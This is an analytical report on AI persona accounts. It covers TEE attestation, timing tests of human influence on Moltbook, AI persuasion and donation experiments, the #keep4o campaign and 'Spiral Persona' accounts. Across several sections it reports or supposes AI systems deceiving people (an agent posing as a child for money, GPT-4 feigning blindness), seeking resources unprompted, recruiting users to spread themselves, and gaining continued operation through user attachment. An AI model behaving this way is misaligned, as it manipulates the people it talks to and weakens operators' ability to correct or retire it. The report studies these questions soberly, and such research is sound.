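Most of what outsiders know about persona accounts comes from the people who run them. When aixbt lost about $100,000, for example, the account and its operator explained the loss differently, and nobody else could tell which explanation was true. Outsiders have two main ways to check independently. Special hardware can show which program controls an account, and the timing of its posts may show whether a person has been interfering.

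### TEE_HEE and the locked machine

On 29 October 2024, less than three weeks after GOAT appeared, an AI account called TEE_HEE started posting on X. Its makers came from the AI company Nous Research and from Teleport/Flashbots, a group of crypto developers. Nous Research's announcement gives Truth Terminal as an example of the problem they wanted to solve. Ayrey may have been relaying the model's output faithfully, but he held the account's password, so he could also have written or deleted posts without anyone noticing. A promise not to do so would prove nothing, because he could not show that he had forgotten the password.

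The makers solved this by ensuring that no person knew the password. They ran TEE_HEE in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected part of a computer that isolates a running program and its data even from the machine's owner. The program generated the password for the X account and the private key for its crypto wallet, and kept both inside the TEE.

Since outsiders cannot look inside either, they rely on an attestation, a report signed by the hardware that shows which program is running. It identifies the program by its hash, a short string calculated from the program's files. Changing a single character in the files produces a completely different hash, and nobody has a practical way of making a different program with the same one. The attestation also has room for a short message from the program, which in this case contained the name of the X account. The proof then works as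 follows:

1. The signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer, Intel, so a genuine TEE produced the attestation.
2. The hash matches the code that the makers published, so the TEE is running that code.
3. The published code puts an account's name in an attestation only after taking sole control of that account.
4. The attestation contains TEE_HEE's name, so the program, and nobody else, can post as TEE_HEE.

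Anyone with the skill can check the signature and the hash by calculation, and the third step by reading the code. Nous Research also points out a simpler arrangement. The program could sign each post with its private key, and readers could treat only signed posts as coming from the AI, so it wouldn't matter who else knew the password.

### What the attestation leaves open

According to Nous Research, an agent without an attestation is "just a sophisticated puppet". Even an agent with one may be carrying out people's choices, although nobody intervenes while it runs. TEE_HEE's makers wrote its software and set it to post every 30 minutes. If they had instead loaded it with a comedian's jokes, the attestation would have been equally valid. Readers of the published code could have found the jokes, so the attestation helps them find out what people put into the program, but it cannot show that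 the program's aims came from anything other than people's choices.

The language model ran outside the TEE. TEE_HEE sent its requests to OpenRouter, a service that passes text to models run by many companies, and the makers acknowledge that they trusted OpenRouter to handle the requests faithfully. The replies supplied the words that people read on X. There is no sign that anyone tampered with the replies, but the attestation would not have revealed tampering.

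The makers also took sensible precautions to limit the machine's independence. Seven days after launch, the program would release the account's credentials to its administrator, so from 5 November the makers could post as TEE_HEE again. They could also switch off the machine at any time, even though TEE_HEE had exclusive control of a wallet.

Phala, the company whose team later launched Spore.fun, supplied the software that ran TEE_HEE inside the TEE. Its *truth of AI Agent* describes two technical gaps. First, outsiders could not yet rebuild the operating system exactly from its source code, which weakened the second step of the proof. Second, the settings file contained secrets that the makers could not publish. They used a zero-knowledge proof, which proves something about secret data without revealing it, to show that the file named the right program. The other settings stayed hidden.

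Phala claimed that even hackers with physical access to the hardware could not tamper with the agent, but others in the industry are less confident. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, written by an employee of a company that uses such hardware, describes a "structural gap" in what attestation can show about a chip's physical surroundings. Flashbots has started a project to design hardware that withstands physical attacks.

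Phala's timeline shows that 34 minutes after the announcement, somebody created a coin called TEE, and that the agent's makers published all their code about two and a half hours later. The coin's first buyers therefore could not have checked the proof. The coin still reached a valuation of $45 million, which suggests they were paying for a story about independence, or simply for something new. Phala says the attestation makes it easy to verify that the coin had no link to the agent. The attestation can show that the agent's code did not create the coin, but it covers only one machine, so it cannot show which coins the agent's makers hold elsewhere. On that point, outsiders have only Nous Research's statement that the experiment was not affiliated with any token.

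### Reading the clock on Moltbook

Few operators provide attestations, so researchers usually have to work from what an account does in public. That was difficult on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. Within days, agents were apparently discussing their own consciousness, writing manifestos against humanity and founding a religion called Crustafarianism. The security company Wiz then found that anyone could access the site's database. About 17,000 human accounts were behind the 1.5 million agents that Moltbook claimed, and the news site 404 Media found that people could post directly as any agent.

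Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate the two kinds of activity by timing. Moltbook's agents ran on OpenClaw, the program behind Lobstar Wilde, which has a "heartbeat" that wakes an agent at set intervals. Moltbook's instructions at first asked agents to leave at least four hours between visits. Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post at fairly regular intervals, and that a person telling it to post immediately would break the rhythm. The coefficient of variation measures this:

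coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ mean gap

The standard deviation is a measure of how far the gaps typically lie from their mean. Here are two invented agents that each post five times between 08:00 and midnight:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Posting times | 08:00, 12:00, 17:00, 21:00, 00:00 | 08:00, 08:30, 09:00, 10:00, 00:00 |
| Gaps in hours | 4, 5, 4, 3 | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 14 |
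| Mean gap | 4 | 4 |
| Standard deviation | 0.71 | 5.78 |
| Coefficient of variation | 0.18 | 1.44 |

Agent B's gaps differ from the mean by −3.5, −3.5, −3 and 10 hours. The squares of these differences average 33.4, and the square root of that is 5.78. Li classes agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced, so A would count as autonomous and B as human-influenced.

Li collected 226,938 posts from 55,932 agents on Moltbook over 14 days. Only 9,838 of the agents had posted at least five times, the minimum for the calculation. Li classified 15.3% of these as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as ambiguous. The autonomous group was 1,510 agents, or 2.7% of all 55,932. More than four fifths of the agents had too few posts to classify.

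### Can a machine keep irregular hours?

The method works only if agents post regularly when nobody interferes with them, and there are good reasons to doubt that they do. An agent that wakes up every four hours may decide not to post. If it posts with probability p at each visit, its coefficient of variation is √(1 − p) in the long run. An agent that posts on half its visits scores 0.71, and an agent must post on more than three quarters of its visits to score below 0.5. Much of Li's ambiguous group could therefore consist of agents that nobody was prompting.

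Skipping visits at random cannot push the score above 1, but a change of schedule can. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, compared archived copies of Moltbook's instructions and found that on 5 February the interval between visits changed from four hours to 30 minutes. This was in the middle of Li's two weeks. The site had also been offline for about two days, and because OpenClaw runs on its owner's machine, some agents presumably stop when the owner shuts a laptop for the night. These three invented agents post automatically, without any human prompting:

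| Schedule | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|
| Every 4 hours for 80 hours in all, interrupted by a 44-hour outage | 1.44 |
| Every 4 hours for five days, then every 30 minutes for five days | 1.24 |
| Every 30 minutes for 16 hours, then nothing for 8 hours while the computer is off | 1.77 |

Li's cut-offs would class all three as human-influenced. Li may have corrected for the outage, but the paper describes removing only gaps shorter than a second.

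Real agents also act at irregular intervals. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined the 100 most active agents that were still running at the end of their 40-day study. By their cut-off of 0.7, 99 of them were irregular. Yet many acted several times a minute, and the busiest had a median gap of 0.012 seconds across 58,995 posts and comments, which is too fast for a person to have been typing them. This shows that irregular timing can come from software, though it doesn't directly contradict Li, who left comments out. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) also found that timing differs between AI products. In automated trials of web-browsing agents, Claude's requests followed a consistent pattern, while ChatGPT's were the most unevenly spaced.

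Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) offer Li some support. In *Agents in the Wild*, they found that activity on Moltbook peaked during business hours in North America and Europe, which they take as indirect evidence that people were running most agents interactively. They may be right, but agents running on their own would produce the same peaks if their owners closed their laptops at night.

### What the shutdown tested

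Li's main evidence that timing reveals human influence is a natural experiment, in which an outside event happens to affect groups differently. After the security breach, Moltbook went offline for 44 hours, according to Li, and cancelled every agent's login. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after it returned, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This is what we would expect if people were operating the irregular agents.

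However, a person had to log every agent back in, including those that then ran by themselves. An agent's early return shows that its owner was paying attention. Attentive owners may well prompt their agents more often, but they may also have read about the breach, logged in and left their agents alone.

Li also uses the shutdown to support the opposite prediction. The share of autonomous agents rose to 47.9% between 3 and 6 February, which Li says happened because heartbeat-driven agents needed no manual reconfiguration and so resumed before people did. That explanation cannot be right if Moltbook had cancelled every login. The shutdown also did not test the method if an early return by either group would confirm it.

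Some of Li's figures are also inconsistent. The overall share of 36.9% conflicts with the 54.8% that Li reports for the full two weeks. Against 54.8%, the excess among early returners falls from 51 percentage points to 33, which is still large. The shutdown's start and end times in the methods section are 68 hours apart. Elsewhere Li dates the start to 1 February, a day later, which would give the 44 hours. But Li also counts 101 comments from a group of four accounts on 2 February, and Zerhoudi and colleagues found a spike in activity on 1 and 2 February, when the site was supposedly offline. Li wrote the paper in under three weeks and warns that errors may remain.

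Other signs of human involvement had almost no association with timing. Li looked for promotional language and phrases suggesting that an agent was completing an assigned task, and separately checked the owners' X accounts for signs such as a lack of followers. The language and the account signs each had an association of 0.04 with timing, on a scale (Cramér's V) from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). Li concludes that the signals capture different dimensions of human influence, but it is just as likely that at least one of them doesn't measure human influence at all. To find out, researchers would need agents whose history they already knew, and Li had none.

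### Where the viral stories began

Li also traced six themes that had made Moltbook famous. For each, Li found the earliest post that contained a related keyword and looked at its author's timing. Li then compared how common each theme was before and after the shutdown.

| Theme | Timing of the first author | Fall in frequency after the restart | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably human |
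| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Probably human |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably human |
| Hostility to humans | Ambiguous | 7.2-fold | Probably human |
| Talk of "my human" | Unknown | 3.9-fold | Suggested by Moltbook |
| Secret languages | Unknown | 1.6-fold | Mixed |

Li emphasises that no theme began with a clearly autonomous agent, but only four of the agents that started a theme had a timing score. Among four agents picked at random from those Li could classify, the chance that none would be autonomous is about 51% (0.847⁴), and the chance that at least three would be irregular is about 39%, so the agents that started themes look much like any other four. They also all posted before the shutdown, so if they kept posting afterwards and Li didn't correct for the outage, the outage would have raised their scores.

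The falls in frequency are hard to interpret because all six themes declined. Li treats a fall of more than half as a sign that a theme depended on people, but makes an exception for "my human", a phrase that appeared in Moltbook's own instructions. The other themes could have declined without any change in human effort, because themes lose popularity over time and tens of thousands of new agents joined after the restart.

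Li also judges authorship by how the posts read, and sees the absurd humour in Crustafarianism's founding post ("63 Prophet seats remain") as a mark of human writing. But the Goatse religion shows that language models can come up with absurd religions too.

There is better evidence that people were behind some of the viral posts. Li reports that Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, found that several of the most viral screenshots could be traced to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist. This evidence doesn't depend on a theory about timing, but it covers only some famous cases. Later studies have often left open whether a person or an AI was posting. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026), for example, did not check that the accounts it studied were non-human.

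Propensity Labs' *Humans on Moltbook* judged authorship by writing style, mostly by asking a language model. It classed two thirds of the 1,000 most popular posts as probably human-written, including 54 of the 93 that Propensity Labs had flagged as seeking power. Posts classed as AI-written were 1.43 times as likely as the others to be flagged. That difference would support seeing AI persona accounts as early evidence of AI acquiring influence if writing style reliably identified the author. Propensity Labs acknowledges that people could have posted AI-written text or told their agents to seek power.

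### Who wrote it, and whose idea was it?

An experiment on Moltbook shows how much an operator can shape an agent without writing its posts. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) ran 13 OpenClaw agents there for a week, with about 400 sessions each. One agent used the default settings. The other 12 differed from it in the file describing their character, the language model, or the rules for memory and for checking their own actions.

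The character file had the largest effect on length. An agent called Explainer averaged 261 words per post or comment, while Oracle, which was instructed to speak rarely, averaged nine. Agents with different models but the default character averaged between 92 and 216 words, and those with different rules between 66 and 93. A character called Contrarian used phrases of disagreement about three times as often as the default agent. Wilson and colleagues tested only one agent per setting, and Oracle's low average is unsurprising given its instructions. Still, the operator's description clearly kept affecting what agents wrote over hundreds of sessions of automatic posting. This also makes it harder to judge authorship by style, since the person who writes the file can change the style.

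The default character file, which nine of the agents used, begins with "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." An agent that later posts about its emerging self may be elaborating on that line, even if its owner wrote nothing and never read the file. *When Agents Talk* (2026) similarly argues that the human-written files determine what an agent on Moltbook believes and which topics it discusses, so a harmful post doesn't necessarily reflect the agent's own intention.

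Agents also got aims from Moltbook itself, since they regularly downloaded a list of steps from the site and followed them. When Moltbook changed the list around 1 March to tell agents not to post merely because time had passed, daily posts fell by 48%, according to Zerhoudi and colleagues. Many agents had apparently been posting because of the site's instructions.

Whether an AI wrote a post is a separate question from where the post's goal came from. Zhang and colleagues found 136 agent names that had together posted an identical message for creating crypto tokens 2,411 times. Software evidently posted the messages, but 136 AI systems probably didn't each decide independently to acquire tokens. Attestation and timing analysis can at best show that no person intervened while an agent was running, not why the agent was asking for money.

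A person can also carry out an idea that came from a model. Ayrey picked Truth Terminal's posts, so a perfect test of authorship would have shown that a person was involved in all of them. But the idea of giving Truth Terminal a Bitcoin wallet apparently came from the model's own texts.

To find where a goal came from, researchers have to change what people put into the agent and see whether the goal remains. Wilson and colleagues did not measure requests for money, but researchers could use their design to do so. If agents with different characters and models kept asking for money when none of their instructions mentioned it, that would be evidence about AI systems, even if a person copied every request onto X by hand. If an agent asks for money because its character file includes that instruction, the request is evidence only about whoever wrote the file, even if the agent runs in a TEE.

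## Can AI persuade people to give outside the crypto market?

Most of the money AI persona accounts received came from memecoin traders, and most of the rest came from AI insiders who enjoyed the joke. Few people would worry about an AI that could raise money only from those two groups. The view that these accounts are a precursor depends on AI being able to persuade people who are not gambling and have no special interest in chatbots. When researchers tested this with real donations, AI did better than professional fundraisers, but the researchers had told it to ask and had chosen the charity that received the money.

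### Ten minutes with a fundraiser

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. They recruited members of the public online, promised each a £1 bonus, and randomly assigned them to a text chat with a canvasser, with Claude, or, as a control, with an AI that discussed a neutral topic. The chats typically lasted about ten minutes, and afterwards participants could give any part of the £1 to Save the Children. The researchers instructed Claude to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and could win prizes for doing well.

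| Who did the persuading | People persuaded | Extra donation per person, compared with the control group | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,528 | 21.3p | 16.6p to 26.0p |
| AppcoUK canvassers | 1,019 | 6.6p | 1.5p to 11.6p |

Claude therefore raised about 3.2 times as much extra money as the canvassers. The ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect may have been as small as 1.5p, but the 14.7p gap between the two effects is well established.

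This is better evidence than anything in Truth Terminal's record in one respect, because the novelty of an AI author probably explains little of the result. The researchers did not tell people whether they were chatting with a human or a machine. Some people may have guessed, since the AI models in the same team's experiments on political opinions replied in under a second with messages averaging 294 words, while elite debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54.

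That difference in speed seems to be the AI's main advantage in changing opinions. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the models write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the models did no better than coached debaters. They did not repeat this test with donations. If the same explanation holds for donations, the advantage will not wear off as people get used to AI, because it comes from typing speed and a large stock of facts.

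However, the money was unusually easy to give, because it was a bonus from the researchers and nobody could lose more than £1. The researchers also paid participants about £12 an hour, so ten minutes of a participant's time cost roughly £2 and produced an extra 21p for charity. Raising an extra £1,000 this way would take about 4,700 conversations and £9,400 in payments to participants.

Truth Terminal attracted an audience without paying for it because people found it funny, whereas the experimenters had to pay people to join the conversation. Drawing people into conversation may be the most useful way a persona can help an AI or its operator raise money.

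The effect on giving did not last either. When the researchers offered the same people another £1 about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect any effect of the earlier conversation with Claude or a canvasser. This matters more to a charity that depends on regular donors than to a persona whose patron has already sent $50,000.

The good cause must also have helped, because Save the Children is a famous charity and Claude could truthfully describe what it does with donations. An AI that asks for money for itself has no such record, though it can invent a sad story. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which works by deceiving them. The agents that posed as children while asking for $20 were manipulating people. The donation experiment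 did not test such appeals, but the experiments on opinions give some cause for concern, because false claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people who had heard more of them were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied.

### Moving people who already agree

A donation of a few pence is a small act, so evidence about other actions is also useful. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults, in which AI models tried to get people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to another website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates. The models raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

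In the first experiment, people also gave an average of 8p more to the organisation behind the petition. This is much less than Claude raised for Save the Children, but the models' instructions were to get signatures, and the money was a side effect.

The experiments also found almost no correlation between how much a version of the AI changed people's opinions and how many extra signatures it got. The changes in opinion came mostly from people who had not supported the cause beforehand, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it.

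This fits Truth Terminal, whose patrons already enjoyed strange language models or traded coins. Critics can fairly say that these people were easy to persuade, but any fundraiser, human or AI, gets most of its money from people who are already sympathetic. A persona account can raise a good deal of money without changing anyone's mind if it finds enough of them.

### Getting anyone to listen

In most of these experiments, people had agreed to a conversation and were paid for it. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), some of the 3,160 participants spent eight weeks using a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy, but only when the subject came up. Others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of these then had a single conversation with an openly persuasive one.

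Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The one open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 21 points. The covert chatbot may have had few chances to argue, since most people rarely bring up economic policy with a chatbot. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that an assistant could quietly turn its users into supporters while helping them with other things.

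Persona accounts operate openly, and Truth Terminal asked for money in public, so the open conversation is the closer comparison. But it had its large effect only on people who took part. Velez and colleagues point out that a chatbot cannot force anyone to take part.

Political campaigns began experimenting with AI that texts voters in 2026, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026). *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites one campaign in which only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied to the chatbot. Between 10% and 20% of those who replied, or about two or three of every thousand voters targeted, stayed in the conversation for an hour or more.

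Tadepalli concludes that the studies exaggerate what AI can do in real life. He adds that Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising in the midterm elections and then did worse than the polls had predicted. This point is weak because advertisements differ from conversations and many other things affect election results. The response rate is better evidence, at least about elections.

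Two or three people in a thousand might still be enough for an AI trying to raise money. A political party needs to persuade large numbers of voters, but an account that messages a million people needs only a few generous donors. At the campaign's rates, between 1,700 and 3,400 of those million people would talk to it for an hour. The average gift also tells us little about how large the largest might be. Nobody in the donation experiment could give more than £1, so it could not have revealed a donor like Andreessen, whose single gift made up all of Truth Terminal's income for three months.

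### Would a model ask if nobody told it to?

The experiments so far show that a model can raise money when instructed to. The precursor reading, at least in the form based on instrumental goals, also requires evidence that models tend to do this without being asked. Researchers instructed Claude to raise money for Save the Children and chose its strategy and the people it talked to, and Claude kept none of the money.

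*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment without such instructions, which had a very different result. The researchers entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The researchers described the decision to ChatGPT and asked it to stay on the subject, but did not tell it to encourage giving.

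People who had talked to ChatGPT decided to give an average of £25.80, compared with £28.30 for those who had talked to another person and £30.40 for those who had talked to nobody. These differences could easily be due to chance. The published figures suggest that the effect of talking to ChatGPT, compared with no advice, was somewhere between lowering the average donation by about £10 and raising it by about £1. If ChatGPT had worked as well as Claude did for Save the Children, it would have raised the average by about £20. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different models, charities and amounts, but most of the difference in effect probably comes from the instructions the models were given.

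ChatGPT suggested much smaller donations to people than it chose itself. When the researchers asked it directly how it would divide the £97, it gave everything to charity in all 20 trials. In conversations, it suggested donating £36.70 on average, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. It went along with people's own plans in 87% of its conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers. This suggests that it was not using people to pursue an aim of its own.

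Instructions can also reverse the direction of persuasion. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) told models to argue for or against a conspiracy theory that people were unsure about, and the models moved belief substantially in the assigned direction. One model, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to promote conspiracies, so training can limit which instructions a model will follow.

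None of this proves that models lack a tendency to seek money for themselves. The donation experiments used short conversations, and the models had nothing to gain from them. Models can also acquire resources without persuading anyone. In 2026, researchers reported that an experimental agent had mined cryptocurrency without being asked. This is relevant to what agents may be inclined to do, but not to whether they can persuade people to help.

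If a model doesn't tend to ask for money on its own, an operator can easily tell its persona to do so. The model's persuasive ability then benefits whoever wrote the instruction. On a larger scale, Hackenburg and colleagues similarly think that if persuasive AI concentrates power, that power will go to the people who can deploy the best models or to the companies that build them.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

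People have also made an effort for an AI itself. The largest case involved GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in May 2024 and that many users found unusually warm. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced it in ChatGPT with GPT-5. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days the company restored the old model for paying customers. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026.

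Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English posts from the first nine days of the protest. In about 27% of the posts, users expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and in about 13% they said that people relied on it for work or other practical purposes. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Many users were also angry that they had lost the right to choose, which Lai thinks helped turn private complaints into a collective protest.

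*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) followed the campaign until the end of March 2026 and collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts. Wu used a small version of GPT-4o to sort the posts. Among those that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31% its way of talking, and 29% users' rights. Both samples include only people who used the campaign's hashtag, so they are good evidence of why people campaigned but not of how many users felt the same way.

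*下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位), reports that about thirty people held a vigil outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters two weeks after GPT-4o was retired, bringing hundreds of paper cranes. A petition to keep the model available had 23,930 signatures by 11 October. OpenAI had said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Campaigners called this figure misleading because ChatGPT kept switching people to GPT-5 and free users could not choose GPT-4o.

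GPT-4o received public support and about six more months in ChatGPT, but it is not known to have asked for either. OpenAI did have it write its own eulogy at the launch of GPT-5, but that was the company's idea. Continued operation is a typical instrumental goal, and people secured it for a model that had apparently done nothing to seek it beyond being pleasant to talk to, which makes this a case of influence by selection.

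People would probably have put some of this effort into saving any popular product. On 10 November 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire two older voice modes of ChatGPT, and users started another petition, *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026). Its argument is mostly about customer choice, accessibility and professional use. People can evidently campaign for a feature without thinking of it as a friend, though attachment to the voices may also play a part.

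Attachment seems to have mattered more for GPT-4o. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports a researcher's warning that a model built to respond to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, and that this is a safety problem in itself. The concern is reasonable even if the model has no wish to survive. If a company finds that a model behaves badly, loyal users can make it harder to withdraw. GPT-4o is a mild example, since in April 2025 OpenAI had to reverse an update that made the model flatter people and agree with them too much.

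But OpenAI eventually retired it. The campaign succeeded in August 2025, when the company faced a sudden revolt by paying customers, and failed once most users had moved on.

In July 2026 an alliance of GPT-4o's supporters, led by an Austrian digital rights organisation, called on OpenAI to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with suitable computers could then run a copy, and OpenAI would have no way to shut them all down. Publication would therefore give GPT-4o more independence from OpenAI than another year in ChatGPT would, although QbitAI sees the campaign's demands as shrinking, since the alliance would settle for a promise not to delete the model. The supporters are trying to get GPT-4o copied onto other machines, as Omohundro's chess robot would do for itself. As of October, OpenAI had not replied.

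According to QbitAI, Anthropic interviewed Claude 3 Opus, the model that came up with the Goatse religion, when it retired the model in January 2026. The model's answers included a wish to keep writing down its thoughts, and a few weeks later the company gave it a blog. People with power over the model thus granted its stated wish with no token price to consider. But Anthropic had invited the answer, much as Ayrey had asked Truth Terminal whether it endorsed GOAT. A blog also costs very little, and the company can close it at any time.

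### Personas that recruit their users

Ordinary users have reported that chatbots asked them for more than a blog. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez (2025) searched hundreds, perhaps thousands, of accounts, mostly on Reddit, to see what people were doing under the influence of their AI. CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, a version of the same work, describes people posting on behalf of AIs that claim to be sentient and keep returning to a quasi-religious idea called "The Spiral". Lopez calls these AI characters Spiral Personas.

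In Lopez's account, the personas convince their users to do things that promote certain interests, including "awakening" more such personas. Users mainly give them time and publicity, by posting the personas' texts and sharing material that others can paste into a chatbot to bring out a similar character. Lopez considers many of the cases fairly harmless and psychosis the exception, but thinks most of the relationships look parasitic.

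These cases come closer than the GPT-4o campaign to an AI recruiting people for its own ends, because the requests appear in the personas' own texts. The models probably supplied much of the content, since people who had never met would be unlikely to think of the same spirals independently. But users could read one another's posts and copy the prompts, which would spread the same themes even if the models had no shared tendency to produce them.

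This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the experiments. Lopez searched for strange accounts, which can show that they exist but not how common they are. The search had no comparison group, and a published post seldom shows what its author had typed to the chatbot beforehand. Someone who asks a chatbot whether it is secretly conscious, and rewards every hint that it might be, has done a lot to create the character that then asks for help.

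*Persona Parasitology* examines what the comparison with parasites would predict. A parasite benefits at its host's expense, so the comparison suggests that users lose something by helping a persona. A reader commenting on Lopez's post offers a kinder explanation, which is that people who believe a persona is a sentient being in a precarious position may see themselves as giving it humanitarian aid. In that case they are acting from misguided altruism, and "parasite" does not fit very well.

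The altruistic explanation makes the behaviour less sinister, but it may matter more to the view that persona accounts are an early sign of AI acquiring influence and resources. People who send a persona tokens as advertising will stop when the advertising no longer works, whereas someone who believes it is a person in trouble has a reason to keep helping even when they can't profit and nobody else is watching.

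## What observations would tell the two readings apart?

An observation helps to decide between the two readings only if it is more probable on one of them than on the other. A trader who sends a persona some tokens as advertising would do so on either reading. Someone who keeps giving with nothing to gain is harder to explain on the art-and-speculation reading. The likelihood ratio puts a number on this difference:

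likelihood ratio = probability of the observation if the precursor reading is right ÷ its probability if the art-and-speculation reading is right

A ratio of 1 means that the observation is no help. Otherwise, the ratio shows how far to move one's odds, which are the probability of the precursor reading divided by the probability of the alternative:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a reader initially gives the precursor reading a 20% chance of being right and the art-and-speculation reading an 80% chance, so the odds for the precursor reading are 0.25.

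| Observation | Probability on the precursor reading | Probability on the art-and-speculation reading | Likelihood ratio | New probability of the precursor reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A persona asks for money and gets some | 90% | 80% | 1.125 | 22% |
| Gifts continue for six months after the operator withdraws | 30% | 2% | 15 | 79% |
| Gifts stop after the operator withdraws | 70% | 98% | 0.71 | 15% |

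If a persona asks for money and gets it, that is very weak evidence of AI acquiring influence and resources, because a popular comedy act would get money too. It would be much stronger evidence if people kept giving when no human was running the account. That is fairly unlikely on both readings, but much less likely if the persona is only an act. If the gifts stopped without an operator, that would be only slight evidence against the first reading, since a persona that was an early but weak case of AI acquiring resources would probably lose its gifts too.

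Most later accounts copied Truth Terminal, so ten personas that got money are much weaker evidence than ten independent cases would be. Ten independent cases would raise the probability to about 45% (1.125^10 ≈ 3.2).

### Why striking cases mislead

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on scheming AI with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Early reports described many striking cases, such as a chimpanzee called Washoe who signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange between a chimpanzee called Nim and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the right signs.

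Human prompting also weakens one of the best-known stories about AI recruiting a person. GPT-4 supposedly hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a test designed to keep bots out, and pretended to be blind so that the worker would help. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. Ayrey similarly prompted Truth Terminal when he asked whether it endorsed GOAT.

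Terrace also proposed a more mundane explanation, that Nim produced signs more or less at random until someone fed him. The equivalent for a persona account is that the model posts about many topics and people respond to the posts about money. A good test has to give different results depending on whether this explanation is true.

### Eight observations

| Observation | Expected on the precursor reading | Expected on the art-and-speculation reading | Seen so far? |
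|---|---|---|---|
| The operator withdraws | Some accounts keep gaining money and help | Gains soon stop | Not clearly. Spore.fun's original agent came closest, but its developers intervened twice |
| Somebody secretly replaces the model with a weaker one or a human writer | Gains fall, at least with the weaker model | Gains stay about the same | No known trial |
| Researchers restart the model many times and reword its prompts | It keeps asking for money | Requests depend on the wording | Not tested on Truth Terminal |
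| The AI and its operator disagree about spending | The AI spends on its stated aims anyway, if it can | The operator's wishes prevail | No known case among persona accounts |
| People with no hope of profit are able to give | Many do, including people with no interest in AI | Few do, and most are fans | Yes, mostly in small amounts |
| The persona's token collapses | Gifts and help continue | They dwindle with the price | Unclear. GOAT lost about 98.5% of its peak value, but reports cover its price rather than later gifts |
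| Operators switch to better models | Gains rise, other things being equal | Gains follow fame and fashion | Not for gifts |
| A model has never read about AIs that seek money | It still asks for money when money would be useful | It does not ask | No known trial |

Moltbook's shutdown in February 2026 shows why it is hard to test what happens when an operator withdraws. Li found that 75.4% of the agents originally classed as autonomous disappeared after the shutdown, probably because many owners did not log their agents in again. An agent can run for weeks without help and still depend on a person for a small task such as logging in.

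Operators also have a financial reason to stay involved. Qu and colleagues expect the earliest self-funding agents to share a wallet with their developer or pay the developer a kind of tax on their surplus. A developer who receives this money will probably fix the agent when it breaks. Researchers who want to see an operator really step away may therefore have to arrange it.

Spending can help tell the two readings apart only if the AI and its operator would buy different things. According to Know Your Meme, Truth Terminal's posts in July 2024 listed computing, a Discord server and paying "some humans to help me out" among the uses for Andreessen's money. Ayrey was happy to pay for most such things, so a purchase of computer chips would fit either reading.

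Researchers could create a disagreement by giving an agent a small budget for its own computing and telling it that its operator would rather save the money. But a model may waver between any two conflicting instructions. Summerfield and colleagues suggest repeating such tests with a harmless story, such as one in which a model is told to recommend one dessert and then learns that another is better. If the agent overrides its operator just as often about dessert as about its own computing, the result isn't specific evidence of self-preservation.

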